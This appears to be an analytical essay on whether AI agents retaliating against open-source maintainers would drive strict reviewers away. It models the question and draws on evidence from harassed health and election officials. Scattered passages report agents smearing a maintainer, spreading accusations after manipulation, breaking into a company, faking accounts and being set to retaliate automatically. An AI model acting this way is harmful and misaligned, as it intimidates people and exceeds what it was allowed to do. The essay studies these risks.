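The basic game also assumes that everyone who refuses has the same amount to lose, but this is rarely true. A maintainer who has a secure job and isn't easily hurt by criticism has less to fear from a smear than a student looking for work. The equilibrium formula gives an odd result when people have different amounts to lose. Suppose three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim. According to the formula, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. A non-swimmer will take the risk only if the others seem unlikely to act, so in equilibrium the swimmer can't be relied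 on to jump.

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested this with 328 students and found that they behaved more sensibly than the formula predicted. In some pairs, volunteering cost one player 10 points and the other 50, for a benefit of 100. Only 5% of the players with the low cost did not volunteer, compared with a predicted 50%. Among those with the high cost, 81% did not volunteer, compared with a predicted 10%. The pattern was less clear in groups of five.

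If maintainers behave like Diekmann's pairs, the person who minds attacks least will refuse most of the agents' bad work. This is efficient as long as that person stays, but it makes the project depend heavily on one reviewer, whose colleagues may have little practice at saying no.

### Why an agent's threat may be credible

A threat is credible only if the person who made it would still have a reason to carry it out after it failed. Suppose a human contributor tells a maintainer, "Merge this or I'll write about you," and the maintainer refuses. Writing the piece would take the contributor an evening, may damage their own name and probably won't get the code merged, so the maintainer can reasonably guess that the threat is empty.

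Carrying out the threat takes much less work with an AI agent. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, invented an emergency that involved accusations against a named person, and told the agent to spread the news. With no further work from the researcher, the agent emailed everyone on its mailing list and other people, and tried to post the accusations on Moltbook.

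It is also hard to find out who is behind an agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees what the agent did, while the company that runs the underlying model has records of the customer's account, and neither can easily connect the two. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face investigated the attack and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. It became clear who was responsible only when the two investigations came together.

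Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, would put an unusual code in something the agent was about to read, then ask the model companies to search a short period of their logs for that code. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator wasn't trying to evade it, and they designed subtler signals for operators who do try. The method doesn't cover agents whose models run on the operator's own computer. They concede that human attackers are just as hard to trace. But a human has to spend time on each attack.

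Human contributors may also avoid smearing a maintainer to protect their own reputation, since someone who has spent years in a community has a lot to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how this restraint can fail. In the model, an agent with a good reputation attracts more business, but it can cheat once, lose that reputation and start again from a worse position. If it loses little by starting again and can quickly build a new reputation, it has little reason to stay honest. The model is about markets for services, but an operator whose agent has ruined its reputation on GitHub can similarly abandon the account and open another.

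An operator can also use agents to attack far more people than anyone could alone. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports Shambaugh's warning that someone who could once target a few people could now reach thousands with a hundred agents. Several agents could also attack the same maintainer, and a single agent can pose as many people, as Mythos 5 did with fake accounts, according to Constantin.

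Letting an agent decide whether to carry out a threat could make the threat more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that if AI agents can bind themselves to keep promises, they may also be able to do so with threats. Such a commitment may be credible only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to delegate it. An operator could tell an agent to attack everyone who refuses its work, and could then stop reading the agent's messages. Pleading with the operator would be useless, so the maintainer would have to take the threat seriously. None of the known incidents involved an announced policy of this kind.

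An agent won't necessarily retaliate just because it's easy. If a maintainer will never change their mind, an agent whose only goal is to get its code merged would do better to try another project. The threat of reprisal is credible if the agent's instructions or training lead it to retaliate, as the matplotlib agent's personality file may have done, or if an attack might get the decision reversed.

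Penalties might discourage this behaviour, even if AI agents feel neither fear nor pain. In reply to the objection that punishment can't work without such feelings, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents pursue goals, which makes their actions predictable. On that view, a penalty could work by getting in the way of an agent's goals. But it would have to reach the right agent or its operator, and an agent that comes back under a new name may escape it.

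### Cheap attacks may carry less weight

If attacks take no effort to produce, people have less reason to believe them. A human who publicly accuses a maintainer under their own name risks embarrassment if the accusation is false, so readers may reasonably treat the accusation as some evidence. If an agent attacks everyone who refuses its work, fairly or not, readers learn nothing about the maintainer from its accusations. A new account also has little standing. Gatta and colleagues distinguish between how good a reputation is and how long a record supports it, and an agent that keeps changing its name never builds a long record.

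Readers can discount an attack only if they know where it came from. An agent that poses as several unhappy users may be more convincing than one that admits to being an agent. Discounting an attack also doesn't undo the publication of a home address or reduce the time it takes to reply. The Decoder mentions Brandolini's law, the observation that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making it. A maintainer may feel obliged to answer an attack that most people would ignore, in case an employer believes it.

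Attacks can also backfire. Most of the comments Shambaugh saw supported him, and the agent's code stayed out of matplotlib. A maintainer who stands firm in public may gain respect, which makes d larger. The chance of backfiring could deter an operator who wants to get code accepted, though not one who enjoys the fight. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that his reply had worked "for now", but warned, "The next thousand people won't be ready." Other people also can't support a maintainer who receives a threat in private and tells nobody.

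Discounting makes each attack less harmful, but automation may make attacks more frequent. In the example of the library with 100,000 users, an attack cost the reviewer $5,000 and followed one refusal in 1,000, so the expected cost of refusing was $5. If readers learned to ignore most attacks, the loss from each might fall to $1,000. But if attacks then followed one refusal in 50, the expected cost of refusing would rise to $20.

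## Would the strict reviewers be the ones who leave?

Strict reviewers reject more of the agents' work, so they can expect more reprisals. That gives them more reason to leave than lenient reviewers have, unless they also care more about the role. Even if they leave first, the effect on standards depends on who replaces them.

### When a reviewer quits

In the example of the library with 100,000 users, each refusal had an expected cost, pL, of $5. Adding up these costs over a year shows when a reviewer would quit. Let R be the number of agents' submissions that the reviewer rejects in a year, and A the reviewer's attachment to the role, meaning the most they would put up with losing in a year before giving it up. Attachment includes enjoyment of the work, loyalty to colleagues and a need for the software to stay in good shape. The reviewer leaves if:

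R × pL > A

Suppose a strict reviewer and a lenient one each receive 100 bad submissions a year, and neither rejects any good ones. The strict reviewer rejects 90 of the bad ones and expects to lose $450 a year. The lenient reviewer rejects 50 and expects to lose $250. If the role is worth $400 a year to each of them, only the strict reviewer leaves. If it is worth $600 to the strict reviewer and $200 to the lenient one, only the lenient one leaves.

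The strict reviewer rejects 1.8 times as many submissions as the lenient one, so they have to be 1.8 times as attached to the role to be equally willing to stay. A lenient reviewer who also wrongly rejected 40 good submissions would have just as much to fear.

### What happens to the group

Attachment varies between people and changes over time, so in a large group a few reviewers will leave each year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 600 reviewers across many projects. Half are strict and reject 90% of bad work, and half are lenient and reject 50%. They share the work equally, so together they reject 70% of it. Each year 20% of the strict reviewers and 10% of the lenient ones leave, and the projects fill every vacancy.

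In the first year, 60 strict and 30 lenient reviewers leave. If half of the 90 recruits are strict, 45 join and the number of strict reviewers falls from 300 to 285. In later years fewer strict reviewers leave, because there are fewer of them, while the number of strict recruits hardly changes. The decline slows and stops when there are 200 strict and 400 lenient reviewers, because 40 of each then leave and 40 of each join every year. A third of the reviewers are now strict, and the group rejects about 63% of bad work.

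That is a fairly small drop, given that strict reviewers leave at twice the rate. Users would still notice it, since 37 of every 100 bad submissions now get through instead of 30.

The outcome is much worse if recruits resemble the current reviewers. The first year is the same, because half of the reviewers are strict then. But as the strict share falls, so does the share of strict recruits. The strict share therefore keeps falling towards zero, and the group ends up rejecting barely more than 50% of bad work.

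If strict reviewers are much more attached to the role, the leaving rates might be reversed. If 10% of strict reviewers and 20% of lenient ones leave each year, and half of recruits are strict, the strict share rises to two thirds. The group then rejects about 77% of bad work, more than it did at the start.

| Share of bad work rejected | Start | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
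| Strict leave faster, half of recruits strict | 70% | 66% | 65% | 64% | 63% |
| Strict leave faster, recruits mirror the group | 70% | 65% | 61% | 55% | 50% |
| Lenient leave faster, half of recruits strict | 70% | 74% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

When the mix of recruits stays the same from year to year, a simple formula gives the eventual result:

strict ÷ lenient reviewers = (strict ÷ lenient recruits) × (lenient leaving rate ÷ strict leaving rate)

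With equal numbers of strict and lenient recruits, this is 1 × (10% ÷ 20%), or one strict reviewer for every two lenient ones. To keep the original balance, the projects would need two strict recruits for every lenient one. Recruitment therefore matters as much as leaving does. If stories about reprisals put off enough strict candidates that only a quarter of recruits were strict, the group would eventually have one strict reviewer for every six lenient ones and would reject about 56% of bad work.

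If recruits have the same mix of strict and other reviewers as the current group, even a slightly higher leaving rate among strict reviewers eventually removes nearly all of them, though it may take a very long time. If 20% of strict reviewers and 10% of the others leave each year, the strict share falls from half to a quarter in about 11 years. If the rates are 11% and 10%, the same fall takes more than a century.

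The rates of 20% and 10% are also quite severe, because they leave little room for ordinary turnover. People give up reviewing when they change jobs or have children, and this probably affects strict and lenient reviewers about equally. Suppose 10% of all reviewers leave each year for these reasons, and reprisals drive out a further 4.5% of strict reviewers and 2.5% of lenient ones, in proportion to the number of submissions they reject. If half of recruits are strict, the strict share settles at 46% and the group rejects about 69% of bad work, so reprisals on that scale would hardly affect standards.

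### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. One of his examples was Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though they competed with lorries. Hirschman suspected that the competition made matters worse. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railways could rely on public money, so losing these customers didn't worry the managers much.

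If the same thing happens in code review, strict maintainers will be among the first to leave once standards start to fall, because they mind most when a colleague merges a pull request they would have closed. Those who remain will be less likely to object to the next bad decision. A few departures could then lead to more, even without further reprisals.

But Hirschman's argument doesn't show that strict reviewers would be the first to leave because of reprisals. A reprisal burdens the reviewer without making the software worse, so it is more like a rise in price than a fall in quality, and Hirschman pointed out that these tend to drive away different people. When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying, while those who care most about quality may value it enough to pay a lot more. By the same reasoning, reprisals would first drive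 out half-hearted reviewers, whether strict or lenient. Strict reviewers are at a disadvantage only because they suffer more from reprisals, 1.8 times as much in the example.

Hirschman argued that loyal members stay in an organisation longer than their immediate interests would suggest and try harder to improve it. He thought this useful because it can stop the people who care most from all leaving as soon as problems appear.

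A member may also stay because the group's decisions would still affect her after she left. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a community that depends on the state schools, and a maintainer who uses a library at work will go on using it after she quits. If she expects a careless successor, she has a reason to stay, and that reason grows stronger as the other reviewers' standards fall. This counts against the idea that departures lead to more departures.

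But staying doesn't guarantee influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could easily discount them. A strict maintainer could likewise remain a reviewer and keep objecting while the others merge what they like.

### Groups that recruit people like themselves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a theory in 1987 that would explain why recruits might resemble the group. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the theory. Organisations attract and select people similar to their existing members, and lose the ones who don't fit in. Over time, their members become more alike psychologically.

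This seems plausible in open source. Maintainers often invite regular contributors to become maintainers, and they may prefer people who share their standards. A strict candidate who sees a project merge sloppy work may also leave for another project.

The theory applies equally to lenient reviewers, though, who are the misfits in a strict project. Suppose recruits mirror the group, and each year 20% of whichever type is in the minority leave, compared with 10% of the majority. A group that starts out 55% strict will get stricter over time, while one that starts out 45% strict will get more lenient. Reprisals would reverse the first group's trend only if they raised the strict majority's leaving rate from 10% to more than 20%.

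A small project can lose all strict review when one person leaves. If a library has one strict and one lenient maintainer and the strict one leaves, the lenient one may invite somebody equally lenient. The project could then go for years without a strict reviewer, and strict candidates would have little reason to apply.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. If people are attracted to organisations that suit their personalities, those who accepted one offer should have differed clearly from those who accepted the other. The groups differed in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement. The experiment tested only attraction, so it provides little evidence about who would have been hired or who would have left.

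Jackson and Chung mention findings that top management teams grow more alike in age, education and similar characteristics, but they argue that other forces push organisations towards variety. They also warn that researchers may mistake one kind of difference for another. For example, if a business unit with a wide mix of personalities gets on badly, the cause might be rivalry between occupations, which also tend to have different personalities. Someone studying an open-source project could make the same mistake. If its volunteers are strict and its paid staff lenient, the volunteers might leave over how the company runs the project, and an outsider might conclude that they left because they were strict.

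### How threats put off able candidates

A theory from political science deals more directly with threats. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) takes its title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", from the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges and officials. The theory also covers smear campaigns and legal harassment, which are closer to what a maintainer might face.

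In the model, a person's ability equals what they could earn in private work. People apply for a public office if it would leave them at least as well off, and the recruiter chooses the most able applicant. Suppose the office pays 100, so the person who gets it has an ability of 100. A pressure group then asks the official for a corrupt favour. For the official, the guilt or the risk of getting caught would be as bad as losing 30, so the group has to offer a bribe of 30. The official ends up with the equivalent of 100 whether they accept or refuse. Bribery alone therefore leads to corruption but doesn't change who applies.

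Now suppose the group can also threaten the official with harm worth 20. A bribe of 10 is then enough, because an official who gives in gets 100 + 10 − 30 = 80, and one who refuses gets 100 − 20 = 80. Since the office is now worth only 80 either way, people with an ability above 80 no longer apply. This lowers the quality of the officials, even though the group only wanted a favour.

The damage grows as threats become easier to carry out. Groups that already use threats make harsher ones, and groups that had not found threats worthwhile start to use them. Dal Bó and colleagues have in mind cases where it becomes easier to hire thugs, influence the media or manipulate the courts. AI agents similarly make a smear easier to produce. Higher pay could attract better candidates, but they would still be worse than those the same pay would attract without threats, and volunteer reviewers are not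 paid at all.

The model is about ability, though, and doesn't predict that honest people in particular will stay away. Its officials who can't be bribed are just as likely to apply as the others, because the group has all the bargaining power and offers a bribe just large enough to make accepting as good as refusing. Still, a reviewer needs ability to recognise bad work, so if able people stayed away, strictness would probably fall and the false rejection rate would probably rise.

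A small change to the model would make strict people stay away too. The pressure group tailors its offer to the official, but an agent that attacks everyone who refuses its work makes the same threat to every reviewer. Suppose any reviewer who is attacked loses 20 points of wellbeing. Approving bad work causes guilt and worry, which takes away 50 points from a scrupulous reviewer but only 5 from a lax one. The lax reviewer approves the work and loses 5, while the scrupulous one refuses it and loses 20. The role becomes less attractive to both, but especially to the scrupulous one.

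An attacker can also target the people who oppose it. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC set out to replace politicians who didn't support it. As Dal Bó and colleagues recount, it told 463 mayors to resign and threatened kidnapping and assassination. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. A nasty blog post would frighten far fewer people. But because FARC chose its targets by their opposition, it didn't need strict officials to have more to lose. An operator could choose maintainers to target in the same way, since their refusals are usually public.

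Threats and poor officials can also reinforce each other. In an extension of the model, less able officials enforce the law less well, which makes threats easier to make. Office then becomes even less attractive, and the next officials are even less able. If law enforcement starts above a certain level, the country moves towards good officials and few threats, but below that level enforcement declines until it collapses. A temporary crackdown that raised enforcement above that level could therefore have a permanent effect.

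A review team might have a similar threshold. Experienced maintainers can defend a colleague in public, block an abusive account and recognise invented supporters. If several of them leave, the next target gets less help and loses more from an attack, which gives the remaining reviewers another reason to quit. This is only an analogy, and unlike the model's officials, maintainers can get help from GitHub and other projects even when their own team is weak.

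### Why strict reviewers might stay

People who reject 90% of bad work presumably do so because bad work bothers them, and that concern could also make them value the role more. In the example, strict reviewers need to be 1.8 times as attached to the role as lenient ones to be equally willing to stay, which doesn't seem like much. Someone who has spent ten years building a library may well be several times as attached to it as a colleague who joined last spring to fix one bug. If the longer-serving reviewer is also the stricter one, reprisals will drive out the newer colleague first.

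But attachment and strictness don't always go together. A founder may be lenient because they want the project to grow and dislike disappointing newcomers. A security specialist who helps a dozen projects may be very strict but could easily drop one of them. The model doesn't show which kind of reviewer is more common, so field evidence from other professions is a better guide.

Existing reviewers may also be unusually hard to frighten because, as Shambaugh remarked, nobody lasts long in such a public role without a fairly thick skin. A thick skin reduces L, the loss from each reprisal, so fewer reviewers of either type would leave. It might help strict reviewers most, since they have survived more arguments. Dal Bó and colleagues consider a similar case, in which punishment hurts popular politicians less. Pressure groups then threaten these politicians less severely, but still make some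 threats.

But if only thick-skinned people last in the role, some strict people without thick skins must already have left or never joined. Projects then have fewer strict candidates, and the number falls further each time attacks become more severe. Recruitment could therefore get steadily worse even if every current reviewer stayed.

### Softening instead of leaving

Approving more changes is a less drastic response than quitting. The strict reviewer who expects to lose $450 a year could reduce this to $250 by rejecting only 50 bad changes instead of 90. She would save $200 but have to approve 40 changes that she knows are bad. If she minds approving each one less than she minds losing $5, she is better off softening. If she minds it more, she won't soften, and whether she stays or leaves depends on how attached she is to the role.

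In the model, a strict reviewer who softens reduces the group's strictness more than one who leaves, although the project keeps an experienced person. Leaving creates a vacancy that another strict reviewer might fill.

Suppose instead that 10% of both types among the same 600 reviewers leave each year, while another 10% of the strict reviewers stay but become as lenient as the rest. The group still loses 20% of its strict reviewers a year, but it has fewer vacancies to fill. If half of recruits are strict, the strict share therefore settles at a quarter instead of a third, and the group rejects 60% of bad work instead of 63%.

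Softening is easier to reverse than leaving, though. A reviewer who has only become more cautious may return to her old standards when the threats stop, but one who has left may not come back if she has found another hobby.

### When submissions drift to lenient reviewers

A group of reviewers can become less strict without anyone leaving, joining or changing their standards, if its lenient members handle a larger share of the submissions.

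The 300 strict and 300 lenient reviewers reject 70% of bad work only because they share it equally. If the strict ones handled a fifth of it, the group would reject 58%. This is also a selection effect, but the reviewers stay the same and only their shares of the decisions change. Their individual rejection rates would still average 70%, so anyone tracking that average would miss the decline.

Drift can happen without any fear of reprisal. Suppose a strict reviewer takes two hours over a submission, a lenient one takes an hour, and all reviewers give the project the same amount of time. When there are few submissions, each reviewer can take an equal share and finish it. When agents send in more than the reviewers can handle, everyone works through the queue as fast as they can, so the lenient reviewers get through twice as many and make two thirds of the decisions. The group then rejects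 about 63% of the bad work it considers, the same as it eventually would if strict reviewers left at twice the rate of lenient ones. Attrition takes decades to lower the rejection rate that far, but a flood of submissions could do it within weeks.

Fear of reprisal can add to the drift if it leads strict reviewers to leave agents' pull requests to their lenient colleagues. Operators could also add to it by having an agent search a project's public record for the maintainer who approves pull requests most often.

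Repeated submissions have much the same effect. A bad change sent to a randomly chosen reviewer has a 30% chance of being accepted. An agent that submits it three times under different names, to a new reviewer each time, has a 66% chance of getting it accepted at least once if nobody recognises it. If all three reviewers are lenient, the chance is 88%. Real reviewers would often spot a duplicate or read a colleague's earlier comments, so these figures are an upper limit for a project whose maintainers talk to each other.

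Drift also changes who is exposed to reprisals. Suppose a strict reviewer refuses 90% of bad submissions, a lenient one refuses 50%, and they receive 200 bad submissions between them. If they share the work equally, the strict reviewer makes 90 refusals and the lenient one 50. If the strict reviewer handles only 40 of the submissions, they make 36 refusals and the lenient one makes 80. The lenient reviewer then has more to fear and may be the first to leave. So drift can keep strict reviewers in their posts while leaving most of the decisions to lenient ones.

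A project can prevent much of this by assigning submissions at random or in turn. Requiring two approvals helps even more. If reviewers judged independently, a bad change would have a 5% chance of getting past one strict and one lenient reviewer, and a 25% chance of getting past two lenient ones, so it still matters who the reviewers are. Either arrangement makes the queue longer when there are too many submissions, and maintainers under pressure may abandon it.

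### If somebody else bears the loss

When judicial employees in Colombia went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of higher pay, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. They wanted to do the same job with less personal risk.

Suppose an employer covers 80% of the loss from a reprisal by paying for a lawyer and making clear that an attack won't affect the reviewer's career. The strict reviewer's expected loss falls from $450 to $90 a year and the lenient one's from $250 to $50. Fewer of both will leave, and the difference between their expected losses shrinks from $200 to $40. If the employer covers the whole loss, reprisals no longer make strict reviewers more likely to leave than lenient ones.

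How far standards then recover depends on recruitment. A group in which the strict share has fallen to a third, and 10% of each type now leaves every year, would start out rejecting 63% of bad work. If half of recruits are strict, that rate would rise to about 68% after ten years and eventually return to 70%. If recruits have the same mix as the group, the strict share would stay at a third, because nothing would reverse the earlier decline. Protection therefore does more good if it comes before many strict reviewers have left.

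The employer now has a reason of its own to want fewer refusals. With 20 strict reviewers who each reject 90 submissions a year, and one $5,000 attack for every 1,000 refusals, it can expect nearly two attacks a year, costing about $9,000 in total. It might tell the reviewers to accept more submissions, and they would become less strict without feeling threatened by an agent. But a company that depends on the code also has to pay for the damage from bad changes, and it usually has more at stake than any single volunteer. If it takes that damage into account, it should tolerate the occasional attack.

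Volunteers can't usually count on an employer, but they can share the risk by issuing refusals in the project's name. Suppose an attack then falls equally on everyone in a team of strict and lenient reviewers. Each can expect to lose $350 a year, halfway between the $450 a strict reviewer would lose alone and the $250 a lenient one would. The strict reviewers no longer have more to lose than their colleagues, but the lenient ones are $100 worse off than before because they now share the losses from other people's refusals. The lenient reviewers might leave, or urge the strict ones to go easier.

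Besides sharing the loss, a fixed rule can remove the reason for the attack. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, reducing the resources that an official controls can make it unprofitable to bribe or threaten them, and more capable people then apply. Likewise, an attacker who wants a change accepted has little reason to target a maintainer who can't make exceptions. But the attacker might still target the people who write the rules, or attack out of spite. The rule also has to be well chosen, since automatically closing every agent's submission would shut out the good ones too.

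None of these arrangements will stop drift if strict reviewers are simply slower, because removing the fear of reprisals doesn't shorten the two hours a reviewer needs to check a submission properly.

Protection can also go too far. In 2002, during a financial crisis, the head of Argentina's central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because the bank was struggling to attract good people. Banks could easily sue regulators over decisions they disliked. Blejer resigned when Congress refused. In Dal Bó and colleagues' analysis, immunity shields honest officials from false accusations and corrupt ones from true accusations, so it reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling these apart and increases it where they are good at it. Protecting a project's reviewers from complaints is similar. If the project can't tell a smear from a fair complaint, protection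 will mainly help careful reviewers. If it can, blanket protection will mainly help those who reject good work or approve bad work, and the project would do better to judge each complaint on its merits.

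## Do gatekeepers who are threatened quit?

Threats and harassment have probably driven some American health and election officials out of their jobs, but most officials who faced them seem to have stayed. It is unclear whether strict officials were more likely to leave than lenient ones.

Some researchers counted the people who left, while others asked people whether they planned to leave or had considered it. Counting gives better evidence, because many people who talk about quitting never do, and others quit without planning to.

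### Health officials in the pandemic

In 2020, American health officials had to announce mask rules, business closures and limits on gatherings. Much of the public's anger fell on them, even when someone else had made the decision. Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, studied what happened to these officials between March 2020 and January 2021. They compiled a list of state and local officials who had left or might leave, mostly from news reports, and analysed a survey that 583 of 2,430 local health departments answered.

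The file records 222 actual departures: 120 resignations, 58 retirements, 20 firings and 24 others. Harassment was reported in 80 of these cases, or 36%. The real share may be higher, since some officials may not have told a journalist about the abuse.

The survey suggests that most leaders who faced harassment stayed. Leaders of 253 departments had been targets, but only 25 departments had lost leaders because of political pressure or conflict. So by the time they replied, at most one in ten departments with targeted leaders had lost one for that reason. This could be an underestimate, because a leader who blamed exhaustion for leaving wouldn't count, and the worst-affected departments may have been too busy to answer.

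The file also includes 30 officials who received threats to their own or their family's safety. Ten left and 20 stayed. But because of how Ward and colleagues compiled the file, it can't show how likely an official was to leave after harassment. Of the 112 officials in it who faced harassment, 80 left (71%), compared with 142 of the other 144 (99%). The rate is lower among harassed officials because those who stayed got into the file only if their departure had seemed possible, and nearly all of those cases involved harassment.

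It is also hard to say how many of the 222 would have left anyway. There were about 2,500 state and local departments, so roughly one official left for every 11 departments in less than a year, but Ward and colleagues don't compare this with an ordinary year. Officials who resigned also complained of too little money, too few staff and politicians who ignored their advice, and 20 of the 222 were fired.

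*Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) analysed 50 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023, which described 87 incidents of harassment, 28 resignations and 11 firings. Glenn and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how common such events were. They had searched for articles containing words such as "resign" and "quit", so they were bound to find resignations.

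The articles show how several causes can combine. One official had worked 10 to 12 hours a day for 90 days in a row. She said she could have coped with that, but not with harassment as well. Another resigned to protect her children, after getting a good offer for a nursing job. In the model of when a reviewer quits, overwork and outside offers reduce attachment to the role, so a smaller threat is enough to make someone leave.

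### Election officials' plans to leave

Local election officials in the United States also have to refuse people, such as a county board that demands ballots it has no right to. They faced more harassment after Donald Trump tried to overturn his defeat in the 2020 presidential election. In the *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 38% of 858 officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. In the Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32% of 834 officials said they had.

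*Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and Shafer, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of more than 650 election officials by the Elections & Voting Information Center. Safety concerns had led 14% to consider leaving. Nearly half knew a colleague who had left for that reason, but dozens of them may know about the same resignation, so the share of officials who left could be much smaller.

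*Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024* (Ferrer, Thompson and Orey, 2024) measured how many officials actually left. The study, done for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, compared the name of the chief election official in each of 6,290 jurisdictions with the name four years earlier. The center's later update put turnover at 41% for 2020 to 2024, the highest in at least 25 years, according to *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (Parks, 2025).

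The table compares these records with three surveys of officials' plans. Ferrer and colleagues cite the first and third surveys, which had 596 and 886 respondents. The second comes from the Brennan Center's *Poll of Election Officials Shows High Turnover Amid Safety Threats*. The surveys and records cover different lengths of time, so the last column gives approximate yearly rates, assuming that people leave at a steady pace.

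| | Share | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans** | | |
| Brennan Center, 2022: leave before November 2024 | 20% | 8–11% |
| Brennan Center, 2023: likely to leave before November 2024 | 11% | 7% |
| Elections & Voting Information Center, 2023: retire before the 2026 election | 40% | 14–16% |
| **Actual turnover** | | |
| 2016 to 2020 | 34% | 10% |
| 2018 to 2022 | 39% | 12% |
| 2020 to 2024 | 41% | 12% |

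The Brennan Center's figures, with one official in five planning to leave, describe roughly normal turnover or even less, since about 10% were already leaving each year before the 2020 election. More officials left than these two surveys implied, perhaps because people also leave when they fall ill, lose an election or get an unexpected offer. The 40% figure implies a faster exit than the records show for any earlier period. A year later, the same research centre found that only about a quarter of officials were considering retirement before 2028. These large differences suggest that the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

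Turnover rose after 2020, but it had already been climbing by an average of 1.6 percentage points every four years. Ferrer and colleagues calculate that this trend would have produced turnover of about 35% in 2022, when the actual figure was 39%. Extending the trend to 2024 gives about 36%, compared with an actual 41%. So about one office in 20 changed hands beyond what the earlier trend predicted. That is a serious loss of experience, but much smaller than the "tsunami" of departures that Ferrer and colleagues say was widely reported.

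### Did more officials leave where threats were worse?

If threats caused the extra departures, turnover should have risen most in the places with the most threats. Large jurisdictions fit this pattern. In a 2022 survey that Ferrer and colleagues cite, 67% of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, compared with 20% in those with fewer than 25,000. Turnover in jurisdictions with at least 100,000 voting-age residents averaged around 35% from 2004 to 2020, with no significant increase, then jumped to 46% for 2018 to 2022. In smaller jurisdictions, it rose gradually over the whole period.

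Age explains some of the gradual rise. Around 63% of officials were 50 or older in surveys from 2004 to 2008, and 74% were in 2020. Among officials aged 65 or over in 2020, 62% had left by early 2024, compared with 36% of those between 50 and 65. The job has also become more complicated, with new voting laws, new machines and the threat of cyberattacks. Gronke and colleagues report that the working week in large jurisdictions reaches about 60 hours at the peak of an election. The typical official earns just over $50,000 a year.

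But age, complexity and poor pay have been problems for decades, so they don't easily explain a sudden jump in large jurisdictions. Harassment explains it better, though the pandemic also made the 2020 election unusually hard to run, which may have worn out officials in big cities more than those elsewhere. By 2024, officials in the largest jurisdictions reported both the most threats and the highest job satisfaction, possibly because the unhappiest had already left.

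Counties with close elections also lost more officials. Issue One's *Turning the Tide on Turnover* covers actual departures in 11 Western states between November 2020 and November 2025. The chief election official changed in 80% of counties where the 2020 presidential margin was five percentage points or less, compared with 40% where it was more than 50 points. About 76% of the departures were voluntary, and most of the rest followed term limits or election defeats.

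This comparison has no figures from before 2020, so close counties may always have had higher turnover, perhaps because many of them are large. NOTUS's *Harassment Is Driving Local Election Officials in Swing States Out* found that turnover among county officials in Michigan, Arizona and Nevada was twice as high between 2020 and 2024 as in the previous four years. But Ferrer and colleagues found that turnover had increased in politically safe areas as well as competitive ones.

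Issue One also reports that every county in Arizona lost an official, compared with 65% of counties in Nevada. But most Arizona counties divide the job between two people, and Issue One counted a county if either left. If each official had a 65% chance of leaving, independently of the other, a county would have an 88% chance of losing at least one. Most of the difference between the states could therefore come from the way Issue One counted.

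The most direct test found no effect. Ferrer and colleagues matched their turnover records to a 2023 survey in which officials said whether they had faced harassment or knew someone who had retired because of it. Turnover was similar in places with more and less reported harassment. They don't consider this conclusive, since the survey wasn't designed to answer the question. The survey also included only current officials. If harassment drove out an official in 2021, the 2023 survey would have gone to the successor, who might have had no trouble.

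Harassment probably increased turnover in large and closely contested places. The rise of about 11 percentage points in large jurisdictions is a reasonable upper estimate of harassment's effect there over four years, because other causes may account for part of the rise.

### Scientists who speak in public

Like gatekeepers, scientists who talk to journalists face attacks for unwelcome judgements, although they don't accept or reject submissions. They can stop giving interviews without losing their jobs, so they resemble volunteer reviewers more closely than officials do.

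In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about Covid-19. Times Higher Education reports that seven in ten had suffered negative consequences and one in seven had received death threats. Some said the experience had made them less willing to speak to the media, according to The Hospitalist, but nobody checked whether these scientists gave fewer interviews afterwards. A count would have been hard to interpret, because journalists presumably needed fewer interviews as the pandemic faded.

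The respondents also chose to take part, as BBC's *Covid* points out. Scientists who had suffered abuse had more reason to answer, so the survey may overstate how common abuse was. The survey shows that attacks can make experts want to withdraw, but it doesn't measure how many do.

In the 2024 survey, Gronke and colleagues found that 30% of election officials had reduced their contact with the public in response to threats and harassment, about twice as many as had considered leaving over safety. Turnover figures don't include this partial attrition because the officials didn't resign.

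### Were the people who left stricter?

None of these studies measured strictness. To do so, a researcher would need to know how many improper demands each official received and how many they refused, then compare the officials who left with those who stayed. The turnover records contain names and dates, and the surveys cover threats, job satisfaction and plans.

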